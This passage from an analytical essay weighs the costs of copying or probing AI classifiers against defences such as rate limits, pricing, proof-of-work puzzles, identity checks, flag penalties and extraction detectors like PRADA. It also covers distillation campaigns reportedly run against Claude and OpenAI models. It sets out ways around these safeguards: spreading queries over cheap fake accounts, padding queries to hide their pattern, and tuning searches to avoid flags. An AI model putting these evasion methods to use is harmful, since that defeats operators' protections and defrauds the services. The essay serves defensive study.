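More generally, let B be the number of queries that the limit allows before the target changes. Probing yields B/q useful inputs and copying yields s(B − Q). The two are equal when

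B = Q / (1 − 1/(sq))

which is about 50,100 in the example, barely more than the copy itself takes. An operator who wants to rule out copying has to keep B below Q. If the target changes daily, that means allowing no more than one query every 1.7 seconds, and a prober can still find 28 images a day. Holding the prober to one image a day would take a limit of one query every 49 seconds.

The cut-off is less strict in practice, because the attacker can accept a worse copy. In tests with real photographs by Oliynyk and colleagues, cutting the number of labels from 45,000 to 20,000 lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points. At one query a second, 20,000 labels take 5.6 hours, so even on the 12-hour schedule the attacker has more than six hours to use the copy. Collecting 1,000 labels, enough for a crude copy, takes 17 minutes. Rate limits are much better at stopping attacks that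 need millions of queries.

Copying also looks worse if a second candidate for the same photograph never works after the first has failed. In that case, an attacker who needs particular photographs to get through, and switches to probing after each failure, uses an average of 1,226 queries per image. On the daily schedule, the 36,400 queries left after building the copy yield about 30 images, fewer than the 49 from probing all day. An attacker who doesn't care which photographs get through can skip the failures and still get 10,900 images through, given enough photographs to try.

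Rate limits have to be loose enough for honest customers. A website that submits ten million images a month for moderation sends almost four queries a second on average. An attacker with the same allowance could collect 50,000 answers in 3.6 hours.

### Raising the price

A uniform price rise makes both routes more expensive but lowers the break-even count towards 29, because the $500 of fixed costs stays the same. The table shows each route's cost in the moderation example at three prices.

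| Price per 1,000 queries | One useful image by probing | Building the copy | Break-even count | Cheapest way to get 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2.63 | $575 | 220 | $580 |
| $15 | $26.25 | $1,250 | 48 | $1,300 |
| $150 | $262.50 | $8,000 | 31 | $8,500 |

At the lowest price, an attacker who wants 100 images would choose probing, which costs $262.50. After a tenfold price increase, probing would cost $2,625, but the attacker could switch to copying for $1,255.

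A price rise affects attackers who want many images least. When the price goes up tenfold, the bill for 1,000 images only slightly more than doubles, because most of the original bill was for things other than queries. An honest customer with a million images a month pays the full increase, from $1,500 to $15,000, and might well switch to a general-purpose model that costs a fraction of the old price.

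Raising the price deters attackers with modest aims. If a useful image is worth $1, probing doesn't pay at any of the three prices. Copying pays only for an attacker who wants at least 578 images when the operator charges $1.50, about 1,300 at $15, and 16,000 at $150. But few operators could charge $150, which is a hundred times the going rate.

### Charging in computing time

A better-targeted defence would mainly burden customers who are learning a lot about the classifier. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder, and so take more computing time, as the account extracts more information.

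To estimate that information, the operator trains a group of models on its own data, 50 of them in the CIFAR-10 test, and has them vote on each query. An answer on which nearly all of them agree counts as revealing little. An answer that splits them counts as revealing a lot, because it depends more on the particular examples each model learned from. The method imagines adding random noise to the vote counts and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. When only two classes get votes, n₁ for the winner and n₂ for the other, that probability is

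½ × erfc((n₁ − n₂) / (2σ))

where σ is the size of the noise and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the margin grows. Dziedzic and colleagues set σ to 2 for CIFAR-10. With a vote of 26 to 24, the noise would change the winner 24% of the time. With 30 to 20, it would do so about once in 4,900 cases.

The operator converts these probabilities into a score for each query and adds up the scores for each account. It then compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

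The puzzle is HashCash, which Bitcoin also uses in a modified form. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it that makes a hash function produce a number starting with k zeros in binary. A hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running the function, so the computer has to try one ending after another. This takes 2^k attempts on average, while the server checks the solution with a single calculation. Ten zeros take about 1,000 attempts and twenty take about a million. The idea began as a defence against spam in the early 1990s, when Dwork and Naor proposed making senders of junk mail do a computation.

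The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The last column shows the accuracy of each copy trained on the answers, including one that an ordinary customer could have trained.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with photographs from another collection | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
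| The same attacker | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with the target's kind of pictures, some unlabelled | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The puzzles made the attacks that used unrelated photographs take more than 160 times as long, while ordinary customers waited 23% longer. But they delayed the attacker who made the best copy by only about half a minute, because the defence detects unfamiliar pictures and this attacker didn't send any. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that familiar pictures may be hard to collect, which is true for some tasks, but a spammer has plenty of realistic spam.

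For the same reason, the figure for ordinary customers is probably too favourable. In the experiment, they sent random pictures from the same collection as the training data. A moderation service's real customers send many kinds of pictures, and a customer whose photographs were treated as unusual by the operator's models could wait as long as a thief.

Solving the puzzles also costs less than the delays suggest. At $1 an hour for computing, 23.9 hours costs about $24, or about 80 cents per 1,000 queries, roughly half the fee in the moderation example. The delay is the greater burden, but like a rate limit, it matters only to an attacker with a deadline. Attackers with more than one machine can shorten it by splitting the work between them.

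Attackers can also split their queries among several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. This isn't very reassuring, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the total information each account has been used to obtain. A hundred accounts used to obtain a little each therefore face far less work than one used to obtain a lot. They suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, with no running total, but leave testing that to future work.

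### What an account costs

The main weakness of all these limits is that an attacker can open more accounts. With two accounts at one query a second each, the attacker collects 50,000 answers in 6.9 hours, so the copy fits the 12-hour schedule that one account would miss. With a thousand accounts, 20 million answers take under six hours instead of 231 days.

If an account costs A dollars and allows m queries before it reaches a limit or the operator closes it, the attacker really pays

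c + A/m

per query. So the strength of a limit depends on what it costs to get another account.

Many services check new customers by texting a code to a phone number. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* describes a fairly light version, in which customers must verify a number before creating their first API key (the credential that lets a program send queries) but not later ones. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive these codes for anyone who pays. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these fees daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the index's *Methodology*, the platforms include Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and a verification typically costs around 50 cents.

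The price varies widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The average was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

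These prices are for a code, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If both had charged the American average, a working account would have cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, which are cheap to buy in bulk, but can't easily tell a physical SIM card in a vendor's rack from an ordinary customer's. A paid service usually requires a payment card as well, and the index doesn't measure how much that adds to the cost.

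The next table shows how the account price affects the moderation example if each account allows 1,000 queries, at the usual $1.50. The $50 is an assumed price for getting past a stricter identity check.

| Price of an account | One useful image by probing | Building the copy | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.63 | $575 | 220 |
| $0.26 (US average) | $3.08 | $588 | 191 |
| $4.93 (Japanese average) | $11.25 | $822 | 73 |
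| $50 | $90.13 | $3,075 | 34 |

An American phone check adds about 2% to the cost of the copy. A $50 identity check multiplies that cost by more than five and the cost of probing by 34. If useful images are worth $1 each, the $50 check raises the number an attacker must want before copying pays from 578 to about 3,700.

Identity checks lower the break-even count just as higher fees do, but they are much easier on honest customers. A customer who needs one account goes through the check once, while the attacker has to pay again for every 1,000 queries. Cutting the allowance from 1,000 queries per account to 100 would affect the attacker as much as making accounts ten times as expensive. It would also make the service useless to most customers, unless the operator raised the allowance for those it had reason to trust.

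Free allowances weaken the identity check. Google doesn't charge for the first 1,000 images a month, so if opening an account took only a phone number, an attacker could pay 26 cents for 1,000 queries instead of $1.50. Building the copy would then cost $513, and probing would cost 46 cents per useful image. The break-even count would rise to about 1,130, because cheaper queries help the prober most. On a free service that allows 10,000 queries a day, an attacker with five accounts, at 50 cents each, could collect the answers for the copy in one day instead of five.

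An attacker can also buy phone numbers from the cheapest country the operator accepts, so high prices in Japan do little to protect a service that also accepts British numbers. Laws can remove some of the supply. Britain made SIM farms illegal in April 2025, and after Russia banned registrations by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those of other countries. Large orders might push prices up a little, though vendors keep millions of British and American verifications in stock. In the month before national elections, prices rose 12% for Telegram verifications and 15% for WhatsApp ones, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying them.

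Rate limits, prices and identity checks don't help if people can get the classifier's outputs without an account. Proofpoint's customers made this possible when their servers returned undeliverable mail with the scores attached.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest recorded attempts to get round such limits involve distillation, which means training one language model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did it with Anthropic's Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

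That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had needed one American phone verification at 26 cents, verifying all 24,000 would have cost about $6,200, or 39 cents per 1,000 exchanges. Use per account varied a good deal, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and so must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each.

A campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was larger still. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), based on a letter seen by Reuters, reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Together, the accounts averaged more than seven exchanges a second, but each averaged only about 26 a day, or roughly one an hour, which is less than many ordinary users send. A limit of one query a second on each account would have allowed over 3,000 times as much traffic.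 Lawfare mentions a smaller case at Google that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, which a single account could send in 28 hours at one a second.

Closing accounts didn't stop the campaigns either. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

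In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It adds StepFun and Z.AI to the companies already named, and extends the accusation to answers from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. The agencies describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and companies that save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so each further query is free until the account reaches its usage limit. Others apparently didn't pay at all, so higher prices would not have deterred them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a trade-press report, mentions stolen credit cards and API keys, and puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

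The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. ABC News also reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times* in June either, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

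Earlier, in July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also said the claim lacked evidence.

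Xia's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against a last round of training on them, because two weeks at the pace of the alleged Alibaba campaign would yield almost nine million exchanges. The agencies repeated the claim about Fable in September, but their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither came out until later in 2025. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so its counts of exchanges and accounts are probably more reliable than the claims about what each Chinese model learned from those exchanges.

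Distilling a language model also differs from stealing a classifier. A classifier returns a label or a short list of scores, while one of Claude's answers can contain pages of reasoning or code, so each query can yield far more training data. Anthropic says the companies wanted particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to use the grades in training. None of them needed a model that reproduces Claude's mistakes, so fidelity and the transfer rate hardly matter. They most resemble someone who copies a classifier to save on labels.

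Changes to the target also posed little threat to the attackers, because any skill their model had already learned remained useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The money at stake also differs. If an identity check had added $100 to the cost of each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, the total added cost would have been $2.4 million. That is less than half of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the training cost of its V3 model, a figure the US agencies consider misleadingly low. A company competing at that level might pay it, or send more queries through fewer accounts. For someone copying the moderation classifier with 1,000 queries per account, the same check would add $5,000 to a $575 project. A thief who only wanted labels would do better to buy 50,000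 from a language model for around $50.

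## How much does abuse detection help?

An operator can monitor its customers for bad content (inputs that the classifier labels as spam, malware or explicit) and for extraction (a series of queries that looks like an attempt to copy the classifier). Penalties for bad content mostly affect people who probe the target directly, because an attacker can collect the answers needed for a copy using largely innocent inputs. The operator therefore needs extraction monitoring to catch people who are building copies.

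### Penalties for flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of a search as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra penalty for a flagged one. What counts is the classifier's label, not the truth. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for something explicit is a flagged query, and an explicit photograph that gets through is not. The penalty therefore never falls on the attempts that succeed.

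In the six searches compared, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The method behind the moderation example's figure of 1,750 made a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. These counts come from a classifier of ordinary photographs, where the class the attacker wanted to escape stood in for "bad" content, so the share on a real moderation filter could differ.

Suppose each flagged query costs the attacker $0.10, which is roughly the penalty if a new account costs $1 and the platform closes accounts after ten violations. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about five to ten violations. An attacker whose posts were flagged half the time would lose the account within about 20 posts.

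Suppose also that the target flags a tenth of the harvesting queries and every failed candidate from the copy. The table shows how the moderation example changes with the size of the penalty.

| Penalty per flagged query | One useful image by probing | Building the copy | One useful image from the copy | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.63 | $575 | $0.005 | 220 |
| $0.01 | $12.16 | $625 | $0.03 | 52 |
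| $0.10 | $97.93 | $1,075 | $0.24 | 11 |
| $1.00 | $955.63 | $5,575 | $2.34 | 6 |

A ten-cent penalty makes probing 37 times as expensive but less than doubles the cost of copying the classifier. Without the penalty, an attacker who wants 100 images would choose probing, which costs $262.50. With it, probing costs $9,793 and copying costs $1,099. Penalties for bad content therefore push attackers from probing towards copying much more strongly than a price rise does.

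The break-even count rises with the share of harvesting queries that the target flags. At ten cents, it is 6 if the target flags none and about 31 if it flags half.

Penalties can still deter copiers, because they also apply to failed candidates. At a transfer rate of 0.3, the attacker has 2.3 failures for each success. If a useful image is worth $1, any penalty above about 43 cents makes these failures cost more than the image brings in, so copying is unprofitable however many images the attacker wants. An operator could impose a penalty that large by checking identities and closing accounts that are flagged repeatedly. If passing the check costs $50 and the operator closes accounts after ten flagged queries, each flag costs the attacker $5 and each useful image from the copy costs about $12.

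Not every operator can impose such penalties. A company that sells moderation expects its customers to send it bad content, since they pay it to find that content. A website that submits ten million images a month, 1% of which break the rules, will legitimately make 100,000 flagged queries a month. Penalties suit platforms that filter their own users' posts. But if the platform uses a classifier that anyone can buy, penalties are much less effective against copiers, because an attacker can collect answers from the seller without risking an account on the platform.

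### How large is the penalty compared with the fee?

Attackers can respond to penalties for flagged queries by using searches that make fewer of them. Debenedetti and colleagues designed several such searches, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. When tested on a commercial detector of explicit images, one of them reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.2 compared with the original search.

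Reducing flagged queries sometimes requires many more unflagged ones. In the moderation example, the modified version of the search made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, an attacker would pay about $419 in fees to avoid at most $42 in penalties. Debenedetti and colleagues say such a search probably makes sense only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

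Salmani and colleagues point out that earlier searches suited only the two extremes. Standard ones treated all queries as equally expensive, and the modified ones treated unflagged queries as free. They illustrate the second mistake with X. A search that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones loses ten accounts to violations but needs about 400 to stay within the daily posting limit. They therefore give an unflagged query a cost of 1 and a flagged query a cost of c*, and minimise

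total cost = N_flagged × c* + N_unflagged

for any value of c*. In the moderation example, a flagged query costs $0.1015 including the fee and an unflagged one $0.0015, so c* is about 68.

In some of Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, searches designed for the actual ratio cost up to 40% less than earlier ones. A full 40% saving here would cut the cost of probing from $98 to about $59 per useful image and raise the break-even count from 11 to 18. Starting with a more efficient search saves more. The most economical one they measured used a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, which comes to about $25 per image. Their modified version would cost $10 to $12, for a break-even count of roughly 90 to 110. Better searches therefore weaken the incentive to copy, but penalties still greatly reduce the break-even count, which was about 1,180 for this search without them.

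### Recognising a copier by the pattern of queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known detector of extraction. It examines how each client's queries relate to one another rather than judging each query on its own.

When a client sends a picture, PRADA records its distance from the most similar picture that the same client has already sent and that received the same label. To save memory, it compares new pictures with only a selection of the old ones. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest customers' pictures to do much the same. Many attackers instead make new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount, so their distances bunch together. The advertiser who tested the toy spam filter did this too, deleting one link at a time so that each message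 was exactly one change away from the last.

Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and measures how well the rest fit a bell curve. It uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

W = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

where the x's are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the a's are constants that depend on where values from a true bell curve would fall. W is close to 1 for a good fit. PRADA raises an alarm if W is below a threshold that the operator chooses.

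Juuti and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of traffic signs. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had made when it was detected.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Juuti and colleagues, altered pictures | 130 | Missed | 440 |
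| Juuti and colleagues, altered colours | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | None | None | 0.1%, with one type of customer left out |

PRADA caught most attackers soon after they switched from sending real or random pictures to sending altered ones. The attack it missed made large alterations, and the distances between its pictures happened to resemble those between pictures of real traffic signs. A stricter threshold caught this attack too, but caused many false alarms for a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, a type of customer left out of the last column. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may therefore not be reliable everywhere.

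An attacker who is detected early can still have copied much of the classifier's behaviour. In the digits test, the paper's own attack started from 100 real digits, and a copy trained only on those agreed with the target on 82.9% of test digits. Another 102,300 queries would have raised that to 97.9%.

Closing an account after 140 queries would also be a weak defence if accounts were cheap. Getting the 50,000 answers in the moderation example would take 358 accounts, which would add about $93 to the cost of the copy at 26 cents per account, or $17,900 at $50 per account. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients could get round PRADA. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that PRADA's detection collapses when an attacker spreads queries over many clients.

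An attacker with one account can try to hide the pattern by adding queries that serve no other purpose. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one, and found such queries hard to produce. In the moderation example, the extra queries would cost $225 to $750 and raise the break-even count from 220 to between about 300 and 500.

### How later detectors differ

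PRADA is suited to detecting attacks that mix real pictures with altered versions of them. According to *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a later defence, PRADA's assumption is a better fit for attackers who want to fool the target than for those who only want a working classifier. An attacker who queries the target with a large collection of ordinary photographs has no reason to alter them, so the unusual distances between queries that PRADA looks for may not appear.

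Some attacks that use artificial images also escape detection. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA detected none of 300,000 generated images sent to a digit classifier, probably because the distances between them were too small. The paper also describes PRADA as too slow for a commercial service.

The operator can instead judge each query by how unfamiliar it is to the target. A simple version treats a picture as suspicious if the target classifies it with low confidence. This method doesn't need an account's history, and it can catch someone who sends photographs unrelated to the target's task. But like the computing puzzles in the previous section, it misses attackers who have the right kind of pictures and penalises honest customers who have unusual ones.

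QUEEN, the defence that tries to reverse a copy's training, also limits how many queries near a class's most typical examples receive genuine answers. Chen and colleagues use learning theory to relate this limit to the error of the best copy an attacker could train. However, QUEEN counts these queries separately for each client, so an attacker with ten accounts could in principle get ten times as many genuine answers to them.

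Schwarzer and colleagues also mention FDINet, which examines the target's internal activity and tries to detect attacks that involve several accounts. They say such methods are often specific to one model and hard to transfer to others. They argue for detectors that measure how much information the queries extract in total, without relying on identifying the client.

### One extractor in 100,000 customers

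Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all customers are honest. If b is the share of customers who are extractors, t the share of extractors that the detector catches, and f the share of honest customers it wrongly accuses, then the share of alarms that are correct is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, one of whom is an extractor, and a detector that catches 99% of extractors.

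| Honest customers wrongly accused | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator would accuse about 100 honest customers for every extractor it caught. Catching 100% of extractors instead of 99% would hardly change this ratio. If an employee spent half an hour on each alarm at $50 an hour, finding each extractor would cost about $2,500. That could be worthwhile if the extractor would otherwise have paid for ten million images a month, which cost $7,200 at AWS's prices, but not if the copy would save the extractor $100.

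PRADA's results look less impressive when false alarms are counted per customer. Juuti and colleagues counted them per batch of 50 queries. A customer who sends 6,000 queries produces 120 batches, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per batch means an average of 0.12 false alarms per customer, or 12,000 for the whole service.

Seeing no false alarms isn't conclusive either. The digits test had 15 simulated customers, and if none of them set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the operator would need to watch about 300,000 honest customers without a false alarm.

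An operator can tolerate more false alarms if its response to each one is mild. Slowing down 100 honest accounts or asking them for identification may be acceptable, but closing them is more serious. Juuti and colleagues suggest giving a suspected attacker the second or third most likely class instead of the first. This might mislead an attacker, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get wrong answers without knowing why.

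A second test can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, counting only customers flagged by both tests reduces the 100 false alarms to one. In practice the two tests may share a weakness, and both could flag the car that photographs the same sign 30 times.

The arithmetic also changes when one attacker controls many accounts. If 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to the extractor and the detector still catches 99% of them, 91% of its alarms are correct. It would probably catch fewer, because each account provides less evidence, but large networks also leave traces that don't depend on what the queries contain. In its February report on the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it had traced them partly through IP addresses and request metadata, and that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

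### What theory rules out

For some models, no detector can work, because a thief can copy them with the same queries an honest customer would send. If a logistic regression has 100 features and returns precise scores, for example, any customer who sends it 101 varied messages has enough information to copy it exactly.

A detector could only offer a guarantee for models that are easy to copy with chosen queries but hard to copy with random ones. If it admitted only customers whose queries looked random, an attacker would do no better than someone who couldn't choose the queries. Small decision trees with on/off features seem to be models of this kind. Efficient methods exist for learning them with chosen queries, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with random ones.

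Ari Karchmer (2022), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved a limit on defences that judge clients by the distribution of their queries and do so in a reasonable amount of computing time. For models that a small decision tree can represent, no such defence can both let honest clients use the model freely (completeness) and stop attackers from copying it (soundness). The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe.

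The problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. A solver receives many random strings, each with a bit that shows whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd. A fixed share of these bits, chosen at random, are wrong. If they were all correct, the solver could find the secret by solving linear equations, much as an attacker copies a logistic regression. With the errors, no known method finds it efficiently for long strings, and the data look like pure noise to anyone without the secret.

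Karchmer's attacker relies on this difficulty to hide its queries. They look random to anyone without the secret, but the attacker can use the secret to learn from the answers what carefully chosen queries would have revealed. A detector that could tell these queries from an honest client's random ones would also solve the parity problem. If solving it is impossible, the operator has to either turn away honest clients or let the attacker through.

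This shows that an undetectable attack exists for certain models, but not that attackers use it or that practical detectors fail. PRADA caught some real attacks after 120 queries. The undetectable attack is efficient only in the sense of being polynomial, so it could take far more queries than anyone would pay for.

The theorem also assumes that honest clients send random inputs. Customers of a spam filter send email, so the theorem doesn't cover an operator who treats random strings of words as suspicious. Juuti and colleagues, however, did count senders of random pixels as honest customers. Karchmer extended the attack to some other distributions of inputs, but only for models that depend on very few features. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that use payment records or links between accounts in addition to the queries.

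If the theorem's cryptographic assumption holds, a vendor can't truthfully promise that a detector of this kind will stop every possible copier of every model without inconveniencing honest customers.

### What the AI companies reported in autumn 2026

The largest tests of detection in practice come from companies that sell language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the companies usually show customers only a summary. Distillers want the full reasoning because it is better training material. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

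In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, and that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

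Anthropic first restricted access to its models' reasoning, for instance by preventing new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation with some models. It then added a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Finally, it made repeated attempts more expensive by tightening limits on accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, charging for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

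Charging for blocked attempts makes each successful one more expensive. If a safeguard blocks 99 attempts in 100, a success costs the attacker one fee when blocked attempts are free, but an average of 100 fees when they are charged. Honest developers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. If the 0.1% is a share of requests, a developer who sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked.

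A reduction of 90% to 99% is large, but the amount left varies tenfold across that range. If the same reduction applied to the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek involved about 160,000 exchanges in total.

The measurement also misses any extraction that Anthropic doesn't recognise, so a distiller who switched to an undetected method would look like one who had given up. Distillers may also have moved to other companies' models, a possibility Anthropic gives as a reason for the whole industry to adopt such defences. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the access restrictions and charges. It doesn't cover ordinary answers and summaries either, which Anthropic used in its own experiment to produce a model that scored 71.8%.

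Anthropic says it lost meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning away distillers who were paying customers. This gives it a financial reason to do less about abuse, which makes its account somewhat more credible, although it also has an interest in showing that its defences work.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about individual cases. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in the first week of July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence. The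 case shows that OpenAI can find and disrupt a campaign, but not what share of campaigns it finds.

According to a later OpenAI report, described in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company closes whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, so that distillers get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. The number of closures measures OpenAI's effort more than its success, because distillers can open new accounts.

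Abuse detection is likely to work less well for classifiers than for language models. Someone who wants a language model's hidden reasoning has to get the model to reveal it, and a second model can often recognise the attempt from the text of the request. But a photograph sent to a moderation service looks the same whether the sender wants to moderate it or use the answer to train a copy of the classifier.

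If the results carried over, having to send ten times as many queries for the copy in the moderation example would raise an attacker's break-even count from 220 to about 480. An attacker who settled for a tenth of the answers might lose only about five percentage points of agreement, judging by the earlier tests with pictures from the target's own data set.

Closing accounts quickly would work for classifiers too, once the operator had a signal to act on. Anthropic closed some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. At a limit of one query a second, an account that lasts two hours collects 7,200 answers, so collecting the 50,000 answers in the moderation example would take seven accounts. Together they would cost less than $2 in American phone verifications, or $350 if each account required a $50 identity check.
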